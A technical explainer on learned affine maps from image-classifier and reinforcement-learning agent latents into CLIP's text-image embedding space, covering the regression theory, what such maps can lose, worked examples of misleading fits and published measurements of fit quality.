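# Linear maps from vision and agent representations into text-image embedding spaces

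## What a linear map into a text-image space is for

A neural network that processes images turns each one into a list of numbers that people can seldom interpret. A linear map into a text-image space is a small learned function that converts these lists into vectors in a second network's embedding space, where images and written phrases can be compared. Researchers use the map to query the first network in words when that network produces no text. Most of the work so far concerns image classifiers, and only a little concerns agents, which choose actions in a game or physical setting.

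The need for such a map is clearest with an agent. MiniGrid is a family of simple grid worlds common in reinforcement learning, which trains agents by reward. *Reward Shaping and Action Masking for Compositional Tasks using Behavior Trees* (2026) describes its DoorKey task as a 16-by-16 grid divided into two rooms by a wall with one door. The agent must pick up a key in the left room, open the locked door and walk to a goal in the right room. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) uses a close variant in which the door opens only if the agent holds the key, has the door directly ahead and selects the "use" action. The agent receives a reward only at the goal. A competent agent should therefore behave differently in front of a locked door and an open one. At each step it computes a vector of hundreds of numbers and outputs a move. The vector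 comes with no description in words, and no number in it obviously stands for "a locked door", so it is hard to tell whether the vector encodes one.

### The vectors inside an agent

An encoder is the part of a network that turns an input into a vector. The source model is the network under study, with its weights frozen. A latent, written z, is one of its internal vectors. In an agent, the policy is the function that turns the current latent into an action. Some agents also contain a world model, a network that predicts how the latent will change with the agent's actions. A world model is recurrent if it carries a hidden state from one step to the next.

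Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, built a driving agent from three parts. An encoder compresses each video frame into 32 numbers. A recurrent network predicts the next frame's numbers from the current ones and the last action. A linear policy reads the 32 numbers together with the recurrent state and outputs steering, acceleration and braking. The policy has 867 parameters for three outputs, which implies 288 inputs, 256 of them from the recurrent state. With the frame's 32 numbers alone, the agent averaged 632 points over 100 trials, and its driving wobbled. With the recurrent state added, it averaged 906, just above the 900 that counts as solving the task. Much of the information this agent acted on was therefore missing from the encoding of the current frame.

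Later agents keep the same division. In DreamerV3 (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023, *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*), the latent combines a recurrent state with an encoding of the current input, and the policy uses both to choose actions. The latent is trained to reconstruct the input, predict the reward and predict whether the episode continues. No term in the training objective involves words. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) explains that history is included because the agent observes only part of its environment at any moment. For example, a door the agent has just walked past may be out of view but still matter to its next move.

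### Closeness between vectors

An embedding is a vector whose position relative to other vectors carries meaning. The usual measure of closeness between two embeddings is cosine similarity, the dot product divided by the product of the lengths:

cos(a, b) = a·b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The cosine of two vectors equals 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Moschella, Maiorca and colleagues (2022) note in *Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication* that the cosine does not change if both vectors undergo the same rotation, reflection or rescaling. Adding the same vector to both does change it. For example, the vectors (3, 4) and (4, −3) have a cosine of 0, which rises to about 0.87 when 10 is added to the first coordinate of each.

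That sensitivity is one reason the difference between linear and affine maps matters. A linear map multiplies the latent by a matrix, Wz, and always sends the zero vector to zero. An affine map adds a constant vector, Wz + b, so it can also shift all the latents toward the target vectors. Papers on the subject often call their affine maps "linear". The aligner is the affine map from latents into the text-image space. For a latent of 288 numbers and a text-image space of, say, 512 dimensions, it has about 148,000 parameters, far fewer than either network it connects.

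### CLIP and its text encoder

Most of this work uses the text-image space of CLIP, which Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, each followed by a learned projection into a shared space. OpenAI trained both encoders together on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet.

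The training is contrastive. The encoders turn a batch of N image-text pairs into N image embeddings and N text embeddings, which form N × N possible pairs, of which N are real. The objective raises the cosine similarity of the real pairs and lowers that of the other N² − N. Radford and colleagues used a batch size of 32,768, so each step covers about a billion pairs. The encoders only have to place each caption nearer to its own image than to the other images in the batch. The group had first tried to predict the exact words of each caption, and found that much slower to train.

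A text-image space can be used as a classifier with little extra work. To sort photographs into cats and dogs, one embeds "a photo of a cat" and "a photo of a dog", embeds the photograph, and picks the text whose embedding has the higher cosine with the photograph's. The text embeddings act as the weights of a linear classifier, since each class's score is the dot product of its text embedding with the image embedding. Radford and colleagues describe the text encoder as a network that generates classifiers from descriptions, and *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026) still analyses CLIP-style models in these terms. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the best CLIP model of 2021 reached 76.2% accuracy. This matched the original ResNet-50, a supervised network, without using any of the 1.28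 million labelled images that ResNet-50 was trained on.

The wording of the text affects classification accuracy, because a bare class name can be ambiguous (ImageNet contains both construction cranes and the birds) and captions on the internet are seldom single words. Putting the name into "A photo of a …" raised ImageNet accuracy by 1.3 percentage points, and averaging the embeddings of 80 such templates added another 3.5. The same averaging produces a concept vector, the mean text embedding of several phrasings of one concept. The word "key" is also ambiguous, so it would need the same treatment.

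The 2021 model was also weak at counting objects and at judging the distance to the nearest car. A reading made through a text-image model will not show distinctions that the model does not draw.

### The procedure

In outline, the method has four steps.

1. Run the same images through the source model and through CLIP's image encoder, and keep the two vectors for each image.
2. Fit W and b so that Wz + b comes as close as possible, in squared error, to the CLIP embedding of the same image. Both networks stay frozen.
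3. Embed several phrasings of the concept with CLIP's text encoder and average them into a concept vector.
4. Map a new latent with the aligner and take its cosine similarity to the concept vector. The result is the concept score.

The second step uses no text or labels. Text can be used afterwards only because CLIP's training has already put texts and images into one space. In *Text-To-Concept (and Back) via Cross-Model Alignment*, Moayeri, Rezaei and colleagues (2023) fitted their aligners on ImageNet's training images and could then score any new phrase, such as "red food" or "in a tree", without further training. Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) use the same kind of map on image classifiers in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*. They also centre the image and text embeddings before comparing them, because the two occupy separate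 regions of CLIP's space, which is known as the modality gap.

A single concept score is not very informative by itself. CLIP's classifier only ranks candidates against one another, and when Moayeri and colleagues search for images by concept, they set each concept's threshold from the spread of its scores. With the maze agent, one would compare the scores for "a locked door" and "an open door" on the same frame, or compare one phrase's score before and after the unlocking. A concept list is a set of phrases fixed in advance for such comparisons.

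Moayeri and colleagues use an affine map, although a deeper network would fit better, because they reason that a more flexible function might change the meaning of what it translates. A deep network could infer from scattered details that a door is locked, even if the source model didn't represent that distinction. An affine map can only weight and add the coordinates it receives. This restriction makes a positive reading more credible, though a distinction that a linear map can read from a latent may still have no effect on the agent's actions.

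Agents add a difficulty because their latents, unlike an image classifier's, reflect earlier frames as well as the current one. The natural training pairs match the agent's latent at each game frame with the CLIP embedding of that frame. Since CLIP encodes only the current frame, training does not reward the aligner for preserving information about, for example, a door that is no longer in view.

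### Probes and captioners

Apart from the division by lengths, an aligner turns a phrase into a linear classifier on the source model's own latents. If t is the phrase's concept vector, then t·(Wz + b) = (Wᵀt)·z + t·b, so the classifier's weights are Wᵀt.

A supervised probe gets its weights from labelled examples instead. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) train a linear classifier to separate images of a concept, such as stripes, from random images, using their activations in one layer of an image classifier. The direction perpendicular to the boundary is the concept activation vector. They then measure how the network's output responds to a small step in that direction, for instance whether making the activations more "striped" raises the score for "zebra". Thirty images from a search engine were enough in some of their experiments.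 However, every new concept needs its own examples, and those examples may share features other than the intended concept, which a phrase would at least name. When Kim and colleagues ranked pictures of stripes by a vector learned from pictures of CEOs, pinstripes came first, perhaps because the CEOs were wearing suits.

The probe can detect distinctions that CLIP's space lacks, because it does not pass through CLIP. Its labels are also easy to get in a simulator. MiniGrid's state, for example, records whether a door is open, closed or locked. A probe would probably be better than the aligner for testing whether one agent represents that distinction. The aligner is more useful where labels do not exist, or where someone wants to try hundreds of concepts in an afternoon.

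A trained captioner writes free text, so nobody has to choose the words beforehand. ClipCap, for example, feeds a CLIP image embedding to a fine-tuned version of the language model GPT-2, which writes a caption. Moayeri and colleagues applied a related decoder, ZeroCap, to their aligner's output to get text from the vectors of ordinary image classifiers. However, the text also reflects what the language model has learned about what captions usually contain, and a caption that mentions a corridor and a key doesn't tell us about the lock. A concept score addresses the lock directly, but the aligner returns a number for every phrase, including phrases unrelated to the game.

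### From stitching layers to text queries

Joining two networks with a linear layer is older than CLIP. In *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, Lenc and Vedaldi (2014) attached the first layers of one image classifier to the last layers of another, AlexNet. When the features were passed across unchanged, the hybrid misclassified more than 99% of ImageNet images. With a learned linear "stitching layer" between the two parts, the error was 43% when the join came after the first convolutional layer, the same as for AlexNet alone, and 50% when it came after the fifth. If the first part came from a network trained to recognise places instead of objects, the error at the fifth layer was 65%. Late layers evidently depend more on the training task, which is a reason for caution when mapping from an agent trained to win a game.

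Lenc and Vedaldi also trained linear maps to undo changes to the image, such as a vertical flip. From the third convolutional layer on, the map that reproduced the features most closely was not the one that best preserved the classifier's accuracy.

Stitching then became a way to compare networks. In the usual experiment, described in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022), researchers train two networks from different starting weights, freeze both, and train only a simple map between them. Kim and colleagues (2018) had tied directions in a latent space to human concepts, but they needed examples for each concept. In 2021, CLIP provided a target space in which phrases already have positions, which both lines of work had lacked.

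Moschella and colleagues showed in 2022 that some translations between embedding spaces need no trained layer. They describe each item by its cosine similarities to a fixed set of anchor items. This assumes that separately trained networks differ mainly by transformations that preserve angles. With 300 anchor words, the average cosine between two independent word-embedding models' vectors for the same word rose from about 0.01 to 0.86. In 2023, Moayeri and colleagues found that image classifiers trained without text could sort pictures into categories named in words after linear alignment to CLIP.

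Whether the method can be used to learn about the agent at the door depends on three things. First, an affine function of the latent must predict CLIP's embeddings of frames outside the fitting set. Second, words must work as queries, even though the fitting used only image embeddings. Third, the map must preserve the distinctions the model acts on. An aligner could reproduce the walls, the floor and the colour of the key, and so capture most of the variation in the embeddings, yet lose the difference between a locked door and an open one. That difference is an action-relevant distinction because it determines whether the agent walks on or turns back for the key.

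## Theory: how the map is fitted and what it can lose

Fitting an aligner is a linear regression. Each of n images has a latent zᵢ from the source model and an embedding uᵢ from CLIP's image encoder. The fit chooses the matrix W and the offset b that minimise the average squared error:

(1/n) Σ ‖W zᵢ + b − uᵢ‖²

Moayeri and colleagues use this objective and point out that it amounts to a separate regression for each coordinate of the target.

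The best offset is b = ū − W z̄, where the bars denote averages, so the aligner sends the average latent to the average CLIP embedding. A latent with no useful information would therefore still get ordinary-looking concept scores, namely those of the average image. Subtracting both averages from the data removes the offset from the problem. Setting the derivative with respect to W to zero then gives W C_zz = C_uz, and hence

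W = C_uz C_zz⁻¹

Here C_zz is the covariance matrix of the latents, and C_uz contains the covariance of each coordinate of the target CLIP embedding with each latent coordinate. Multiplying by the inverse of C_zz corrects for correlations between latent coordinates, so that information they share doesn't count twice.

Multiplying every latent by an invertible matrix M before fitting changes the solution from W to WM⁻¹ but leaves the mapped vectors exactly the same, so the scale of the latents does not affect the result. Suppose the lock on a door appears in the agent's latent at a hundredth of the size of everything else, too small to affect the policy. The fitted map can multiply it by 100 if that helps predict the CLIP embeddings. A clear concept score is therefore not evidence that the concept is prominent in the source model.

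### Held-out data, ridge and rotation

R² compares the remaining error with the variance of the targets:

R² = 1 − Σ‖uᵢ − W zᵢ − b‖² / Σ‖uᵢ − ū‖²

R² is only informative on images outside the fitting set. If p latent coordinates are unrelated to the targets, regression on n images still produces an R² of about p/(n − 1) on those images. With 2,048 coordinates, this is 0.20 for 10,000 images and below 0.002 for the 1.28 million training images of ImageNet. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found that the same ratio of width to sample size inflates several standard measures of similarity between networks. They shuffle which image goes with which and see what score remains, and this would work for an aligner too. They warn that grouped samples need a shuffle that respects the groups. This applies to game frames from one episode, since neighbouring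 frames are nearly identical.

Ridge regression adds a penalty λ‖W‖² to the average error, which changes the solution to

W = C_uz (C_zz + λI)⁻¹

*Compatibility of Face Embeddings Across Deep Neural Networks* (2026), which compares several linear maps between face-recognition models, includes ridge regression to prevent overfitting when training samples are few. Along each principal direction of the latents, ridge multiplies the least-squares coefficient by s/(s + λ), where s is the variance in that direction. It therefore shrinks rare distinctions most, regardless of how much they matter to the agent. For example, a latent coordinate might equal 1 when the door is locked and −1 otherwise, and be uncorrelated with the rest. With λ = 0.1, it keeps 91% of its coefficient if the door is locked in half the frames, but only 28% if it is locked in one frame in a hundred.

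The orthogonal, or Procrustes, version allows only rotations and reflections of the centred latents. It minimises Σ‖Q zᵢ − uᵢ‖² subject to QᵀQ = I. The singular value decomposition of C_uz is LΣRᵀ, where L and R are orthogonal and Σ is diagonal, and the solution is Q = LRᵀ. Researchers have long used this method to align the word vectors of different languages, as *Latent Space Translation via Semantic Alignment* (2023) recounts. An orthogonal map preserves all lengths, distances and angles. Least squares and ridge generally preserve none of these.

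This guarantee holds only if the target has at least as many dimensions as the source, so no matrix from 2,048 to 512 dimensions satisfies QᵀQ = I. The closest equivalent is a matrix with orthonormal rows, which projects the latents onto 512 directions and discards their components orthogonal to those directions.

Restricting the map to be orthogonal also makes the fit worse. In *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026), affine maps between the latent spaces of autoencoders (networks trained to reproduce their input) reached an average cosine of 0.94 with the target latents on handwritten digits, against 0.90 for orthogonal maps. *Unsupervised Latent Space Alignment with Hyperspherical Geodesic Matching* (2026) uses only orthogonal maps for pairs of identical models trained separately, and notes that orthogonal or affine maps have often sufficed in earlier work. An agent and CLIP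 have much less in common than two such models, so an aligner between them probably needs to be able to stretch some directions and discard others.

### Moving the latent or moving the phrase

A concept score compares a latent with a phrase after mapping one into the other's space. The usual choice is to map the latent into the text-image space. One can instead map the concept vector t into the latent space as classifier weights Wᵀt, which need no further fitting and give the same dot products apart from a constant.

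One could also fit a new regression from CLIP embeddings to latents, with the matrix V = C_zu C_uu⁻¹, and map the phrase to Vt. This generally gives a different vector, and Moayeri and colleagues found it less effective. They suggest this is because CLIP's space has fewer dimensions than the latent spaces of most models they studied, and a regression with fewer predictors explains less variance. A linear map from 512 dimensions can also reach at most a 512-dimensional subspace of a 2,048-dimensional space.

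Another cause is probably that the reverse regression is fitted on image embeddings but receives a text embedding at query time, from the other side of the modality gap. The fit does not constrain the map in directions along which the image embeddings never vary. *Canonicalizing Multimodal Contrastive Representation Learning* (Gupta, Kansal and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem for maps between independently trained text-image models, such as CLIP and FLAVA, that were fitted only on images and then applied to text. An unrestricted linear map and a small nonlinear network both brought matching images closer together than an orthogonal map did, but both did worse on text and at classifying mapped images by mapped text. The orthogonal map raised the cosine between matching pet photographs from near zero to between 0.8 and 0.9, and it also aligned the two models' text embeddings. The forward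 aligner avoids the problem because it leaves text embeddings unchanged.

The theory in the same paper supports using the transpose. Suppose two models with equal dimensions assign the same dot product to every image-text pair, and a matrix A maps the first model's image embeddings to the second's. To preserve the dot products, the inverse transpose of A must map the first model's text embeddings to the second's, so Aᵀ maps the second model's text embeddings back to the first's. If A is orthogonal, its transpose equals its inverse, so using either one gives the same result.

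### Directions that map to zero

Suppose a source model's latents have 2,048 numbers and the text-image space has 512 dimensions. W has 512 rows, so its rank is at most 512, and it maps at least 2,048 − 512 = 1,536 independent directions of the latent space to zero. If two latents z₁ and z₂ differ only along these directions, then W z₁ + b = W z₂ + b, and every phrase gets the same score for both.

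The number 1,536 is a count of directions and a poor measure of how much information disappears, because real latents may barely vary along most of those directions. If all the latents lay in a 300-dimensional subspace, a map to 512 dimensions could in principle keep everything. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* proves that linear classifiers need at least k dimensions to read k concepts in all their combinations, however many values each concept can take. This minimum does not rule out several hundred concepts in CLIP's 512-dimensional space, including "locked".

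The variety of the target images often sets a tighter limit. Every column of C_uz is a weighted sum of centred CLIP embeddings, so the rank of W cannot exceed the number of directions in which those embeddings vary. Frames from a single grid world look much alike. If their CLIP embeddings varied in only 20 directions, W would have rank at most 20 and would send at least 268 directions of a 288-number latent to zero, even though the target space has more dimensions than the latent. In practice, faint variation in other directions would keep the rank higher, but the differences it preserved would be very small after mapping.

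### Does an affine map leave the content alone?

Moayeri and colleagues argue that because the aligner is a simple affine transformation, it "minimally changes the content" of the latent. This argument is right about what the map can add. Suppose a latent has one coordinate for the colour of the key and one for the colour of the door, each +1 or −1, and that the key fits only when the colours match. The product of the two coordinates is then +1 when the key fits and −1 when it doesn't. If all four combinations are equally common, the product is uncorrelated with both coordinates, so the best affine predictor of it is a constant, with R² = 0. A deeper network could compute the match by multiplying the coordinates.

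The argument does not cover what the map can remove. The objective measures only the error in predicting CLIP embeddings and has no term for keeping latents apart, so the map preserves a difference between two latents only to the extent that the difference helps with that prediction.

Some older experiments allow a rough check on image and word encoders. In *Do Neural Network Cross-Modal Mappings Really Bridge Modalities?*, Collell and Moens (2018) trained maps between image features and word or text vectors, then measured how many of each mapped vector's ten nearest neighbours it shared with its source vector and with its target vector. When a linear map took 2,048-dimensional image features to word vectors on ImageNet data, the mapped vectors shared 68% of their neighbours with the source and only 26% with the target. The overlap was larger with the source in every combination they tried.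 This gives Moayeri and colleagues some support, but 68% was near the top of the range. On Wikipedia sections paired with images, the linear map kept only about 24% of the source neighbours.

Maps with random, untrained weights changed even less. On one test, the similarity between word vectors had a correlation with human ratings of 0.801 before a random linear map and 0.798 after it. But these random maps had 2,048 outputs, at least as many as their inputs, which is enough to preserve all the input information.

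Collell and Moens also point out that a perfect fit would make the mapped vectors equal to the targets, so they would have the same neighbours. This complicates the claim that content survives, because the better an aligner fits, the more closely the mapped latents follow CLIP's arrangement of the images. A high R² therefore cannot show that the source model's own arrangement has survived, unless the two arrangements already agreed. Image encoders resemble CLIP's image encoder much more than they resemble word vectors, so their mapped latents could share many neighbours with both the source latents and the CLIP targets, but there is less reason to assume this for an agent.

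### Two worked examples

Two small cases show how a good fit can mislead. In both, a is the type of room (+1 for a dungeon, −1 for a kitchen) and b is the state of the lock (+1 for locked, −1 for unlocked). The data are centred, so the offset is zero and b can denote the lock instead. CLIP's embedding of a frame depends only on the type of room and equals a·v, where v is a fixed unit vector.

In the first case, the latent is (a, b), with a and b independent and each value equally likely. C_zz is then the identity matrix. C_uz has the column v for the room and a column of zeros for the lock, because the lock is uncorrelated with the embedding. The solution is W = (v, 0), which maps (a, b) to a·v. The prediction is exact, so R² = 1. The latents (1, 1) and (1, −1), a dungeon with a locked door and one with an unlocked door, both map to v, so no phrase can separate them, not even "a locked door".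 A policy that reads the latent directly could still walk through the unlocked door and turn back at the locked one.

The result hardly changes if CLIP encodes the lock faintly. Let the embedding be a·v + 0.1·b·w, where w is a unit vector orthogonal to v. The lock then accounts for 0.01 of a total variance of 1.01, or about 1%, so an aligner that dropped it would still have an R² of 0.99. An aligner that kept it would map the two dungeon latents to vectors with a cosine of 0.98, so their concept scores would differ only slightly. The correct least-squares coefficient is also zero for anything the agent remembers that is unrelated to the current frame.

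In the second case the latent contains only b. In the training frames, a and b have a correlation of 0.8, so 90% of frames show either a dungeon with a locked door or a kitchen with an unlocked one. The slope of the regression is the covariance divided by the variance of b, 0.8/1 = 0.8, so the aligner maps b to 0.8·b·v. The remaining error is the average of (a − 0.8b)², which is 1 − 1.28 + 0.64 = 0.36, and R² is 0.64. The concept vector for "dungeon" has a positive dot product with v, so the query gives a high score whenever the door is locked. The agent would appear to recognise dungeons, although the latent contains only the state of the door.

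Held-out frames from the same levels would not reveal the mistake, because they have the same correlation. It appears only when the levels change:

| Correlation of room and lock in the new frames | Frames in which "dungeon" gives the right answer | R² of the old aligner |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 90% | 0.64 |
| 0 | 50% | −0.64 |
| −0.8 | 10% | −1.92 |

A negative R² means the aligner predicts worse than the average embedding would. If the aligner had been fitted on frames in which room and lock varied independently, both the slope and R² would have been zero, which is correct for a latent with no information about the room. Frames like these are easy to produce in a simulator.

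Similar failures occur in stitching experiments with real networks. In *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) stitched networks trained on entirely different tasks and kinds of data into image classifiers. They even succeeded with clustered random noise in place of a network, which can work because an affine map can send the centre of each cluster to the region of one class. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) reports that a stitching layer can exploit cues that predict the task but that neither network had encountered in training. An aligner has to match whole embeddings, not just class labels, which leaves less room for such shortcuts but, as the second example shows, doesn't eliminate them.

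### Concepts as directions

One possible reason that a linear map fits well between two separately trained networks is that both encode concepts as directions, as the linear representation hypothesis claims. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) states the hypothesis as the claim that certain semantic attributes correspond to specific directions. The best-known formal definition, by Park and colleagues, concerns the vectors that a language model assigns to its possible output words. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) restates it as a requirement that if two words differ only in one concept, such as "king" and "queen", the difference between their vectors is a positive multiple of a vector fixed for that concept.

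If the hypothesis held exactly for both networks, a perfect aligner would exist. Suppose each latent z is a sum Σ cᵢpᵢ, where cᵢ is the value of concept i and pᵢ its direction, and each CLIP embedding u is a sum Σ cᵢqᵢ over the same concepts. If no pᵢ is a linear combination of the others, some matrix W sends every pᵢ to its qᵢ, so Wz = u for every image. For the source model, it is enough that a linear probe can recover each cᵢ from z. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) treats this weaker condition, linear decodability, as a separate claim from linear representation.

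The same algebra applies to concepts that only one of the networks encodes. If only the source model encodes a concept, the map sends it to zero, as it did with the lock in the first example, unless the concept helps to predict something else in CLIP's embedding. The map predicts a concept found only in CLIP from whatever correlated concepts the latent contains, as it predicted the dungeon from the lock. Both kinds of concept probably occur with real models, so a single aligner can make both errors.

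How much support the linear representation hypothesis has depends on the version. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) finds that the term is used for several different claims, mostly about language models. A substantial share of the work assumes the hypothesis to justify linear tools such as probes, rather than testing it. A study that assumes the hypothesis in order to use an aligner cannot count the aligner's output as support for it.

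### Why compositional generalization favours linear structure

*Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* argues that, under certain conditions, the embeddings of image encoders must have linear structure. Vision models should be able to recognise familiar concepts in unfamiliar combinations, such as a person sitting on a cat. The paper examines what the embeddings must look like if linear classifiers on top of them can do this.

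The paper sets three requirements. Every combination of concept values must have a region of the embedding space where the classifiers identify it correctly. Classifiers trained on a permitted subset of combinations must be correct on all the others. Retraining on a different permitted subset must not change the predicted probabilities. For concepts with two values and classifiers trained by gradient descent with the standard cross-entropy loss, these requirements imply that each embedding is a sum of one vector per concept. Changing one concept always adds the same vector, whatever the other concepts are, and the vectors for different concepts are at right angles.

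The proof relies on the known result that gradient descent on separable data approaches the boundary with the widest margin. The third requirement then forces every training point to lie exactly on that margin, so changing one concept cannot affect the classifier for another. This gives the constant shift and the right angles.

Actual models match the theory only partly. The paper fitted such sums to the embeddings of CLIP, SigLIP (a similar text-image model) and DINO (an image encoder trained without text), using mostly synthetic images with controlled shapes, colours and positions. The sums explained 40% to 60% of the variance, against 12% to 42% for a random baseline. This R² measures structure within one model and is a different quantity from an aligner's R². The average cosine between the directions of different concepts was 0.09 to 0.12, compared with 0.32 in an untrained network. Models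 with a better linear fit also classified unseen combinations more accurately, as the theory predicts, although better training could have caused both.

This makes linear maps between general-purpose image encoders less surprising, but it gives less reason to expect them from agent representations. The theorem applies to a model whose concepts linear classifiers can read in every combination, and reward training does not require this. A policy for the maze has to compute whether the way forward is open, and it could do that in a single nonlinear step without a separate direction for "locked". The paper also leaves out how attributes attach to objects, and in a room with two doors it matters which one is locked.

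### The convergence hypothesis and its critics

A broader reason for optimism would be that all capable models come to represent the world in much the same way, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024 as the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. Their main evidence came from 1,024 captioned Wikipedia images. For each pair, they measured the overlap between the image's ten nearest neighbours according to a vision model and the caption's ten nearest neighbours according to a language model. The overlap increased with the language model's ability.

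The evidence has since weakened. Gröger and colleagues recomputed the comparison for 204 pairs of vision and language models, applying the shuffling correction for width and number of layers searched. A measure based on the best orthogonal map had a correlation of 0.89 with the language model's ability before the correction, but only 0.39 after it. The correlation for neighbour overlap stayed at about 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that the models' representations are becoming more alike in which items are close together, but not in the distances between items. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) likewise argues that relations converge but metric geometry does not.

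Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, doubt even the agreement on neighbours. With only 1,024 images, two models may share a nearest neighbour because the set contains no closer match. For one vision model and one language model, the overlap at ten neighbours fell from 0.135 on the original set to 0.008 on a set of 15 million images. It remained stable when the number of neighbours was kept at 1% of the collection. Ten out of 1,024 is about 1%, so they consider the agreement that Gröger and colleagues call local to be coarse. Their reading seems more convincing, because pairs of models of the same modality remained far more consistent than vision-language pairs on the larger collections.

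That last result matters most for aligners, which are fitted between two image encoders. On ImageNet, Koepke and colleagues correlated the pairwise distances in one model with those in another. Two vision models from different families reached about 0.82, while vision and language models reached only 51% to 58% of the level that vision models reach among themselves. An aligner does not need language models to agree with vision models on their own, because CLIP's training has tied text to images. The critics' results therefore cast little doubt on the fitting step. They are more worrying for fine distinctions, because images and texts agreed on categories but diverged within them, and a locked door and an open door belong to the same category. CLIP may do better than the models Koepke and colleagues studied, which were trained separately.

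*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) accepts that representations converge but finds no consensus on what they converge towards. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects that apparent agreement between models may partly reflect spurious correlation instead of shared content. The second worked example is a small instance of this, since a latent with no information about the room predicted 64% of the variance in the room's embeddings.

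Convergence between two models does not guarantee that an affine map can align them exactly. They could agree on every item's neighbours while one is a curved distortion of the other. An affine map can also be exact between models with different neighbours, if one stretches a direction that the other compresses. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) derives a bound on the error after stitching from the agreement between two models' pairwise similarities, but a bound on task error does not guarantee that a particular distinction survives.

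Gupta and colleagues give a more direct argument, which applies only to text-image models. In contrastive training, the ideal score for an image and a text is the logarithm of how much more often they occur together than chance would predict, plus a constant. This score depends on the data, not the architecture. If we also assume that each dataset filters images and texts independently of one another, the ideal scores of models trained on different datasets also differ only by a constant.

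Suppose two models give the same dot products between images and a fixed set of texts. Let G and G̃ be the matrices whose columns are the two models' embeddings of those texts, and let f(x) and f̃(x) be their embeddings of an image x. Then G̃ᵀf̃(x) = Gᵀf(x) for every image. If G̃ is invertible, then f̃(x) = (G̃ᵀ)⁻¹Gᵀf(x), so a linear map takes the first model's image embeddings to the second's. Because both models scale their embeddings to length 1, this map must also be orthogonal if the images are varied enough.

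The argument applies only if both models have a text encoder. Image classifiers and agents trained by reward have none, so only measurement can show whether a linear map from either to CLIP fits well.

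## Measurements of fit between image encoders and CLIP

The broadest measurements of how well an affine map fits come from Moayeri and colleagues, who compared 27 image encoders in 2023. Eight were versions of CLIP. The other 19 were trained only on ImageNet and were either ResNets, which are convolutional networks, or vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and process them with attention. Some of these 19 learned from labels and others by self-supervision, which needs no labels and trains a network, for example, to give similar vectors to two altered copies of one picture. Three of the ResNets were also trained to resist adversarial perturbations, which are small changes to an image designed to cause errors. None of the results in this section cover agents.

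For each pair of models, Moayeri and colleagues fitted a linear map on ImageNet's training images and evaluated it on the test images. For text queries, the target was always CLIP ViT-B/16, which has 512 output dimensions and about 80 million parameters, compared with about 25 million for most of the source models. They fitted the maps by gradient descent, in about six passes through the data, instead of computing the exact solution, which is not sensitive to the scale of the latents as gradient descent is. Some models' latents varied so little that the maps fit poorly until the researchers rescaled all the latents to the same variance.

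### R² and retained accuracy

R² was above 0.6 for many pairs, and highest between models with the same architecture or type of training. For a least-squares map, the overall correlation between the centred predictions and the centred targets is the square root of R², so an R² of 0.6 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.77. The predictions then have only 60% of the targets' variance, so mapped latents lie closer to the average image than CLIP's own embeddings do, and their concept scores tend to be less spread out. A threshold chosen on CLIP's own embeddings would be wrong for the mapped latents, so it is better to set thresholds from the mapped scores, as Moayeri and colleagues did.

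R² is an average over all directions of the target space, weighted by variance. A value of 0.6 could mean that the map predicts every direction moderately well, or that it predicts the high-variance directions almost perfectly and misses many low-variance ones.

Retained accuracy, which is easier to relate to a task, is the accuracy of the target model's classifier on mapped latents divided by its accuracy on the target's own embeddings. Models from various families retained accuracy well when mapped to CLIP, which surprised Moayeri and colleagues because CLIP had learned from different data and with a very different objective. Supervised vision transformers did best as source models. In some cases, the target's classifier was more accurate on their mapped latents than on the target's own embeddings. The group attributes this to richer latents, which make classification easier.

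Retained accuracy measures how much information about the classes gets through the map, and it can be high without a close fit. A perfect copy of the target's embeddings would score exactly 1, so a ratio above 1 means the mapped latents differ from those embeddings in a way that helps the classifier. Retained accuracy also doesn't capture differences within a class, since accuracy would not fall if the map made all images of one class identical.

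In the opposite direction, from CLIP to the other models, retained accuracy was not high. Moayeri and colleagues again attribute this to CLIP having fewer dimensions, and they found the same pattern in general when mapping to a space with more dimensions. This also affects some maps into CLIP, because several of the small transformers have fewer than 512 dimensions. The driving agent described earlier has an even smaller encoding, with 32 numbers per frame, so an affine map from that encoding alone could reach at most 32 of CLIP's 512 dimensions.

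### Training images and training objectives

In a test with three source models, an aligner fitted on about a fifth of ImageNet's training images, or roughly 256,000, was enough to recover the target model's accuracy. Images from about a third of the classes were also enough, so the map carried over to classes absent from the fitting set. The target was SimCLR, a self-supervised ResNet, and the numbers for CLIP could differ. The images were also varied photographs. The same number of frames from one maze would vary far less, so the result gives little guidance on how many frames an aligner for an agent would need.

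Moayeri and colleagues also fitted maps between the top 40 principal components of each model. They scaled each row of the resulting matrix to length 1 and summed its squared entries within five places of the diagonal. If all the squared entries were equal, this sum would be about 0.28 (11/40). Among four CLIP models, the matrix was almost diagonal. The main components also corresponded closely among supervised ResNets and among self-supervised ResNets, which means that the largest directions of variation were similar and came in a similar order.

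Among supervised vision transformers, the components did not correspond in this way, although these models had the highest retained accuracy. A good aligner evidently doesn't require matching components, because it can recombine them. The 40 largest components also leave out small variations, probably including details such as the state of a lock.

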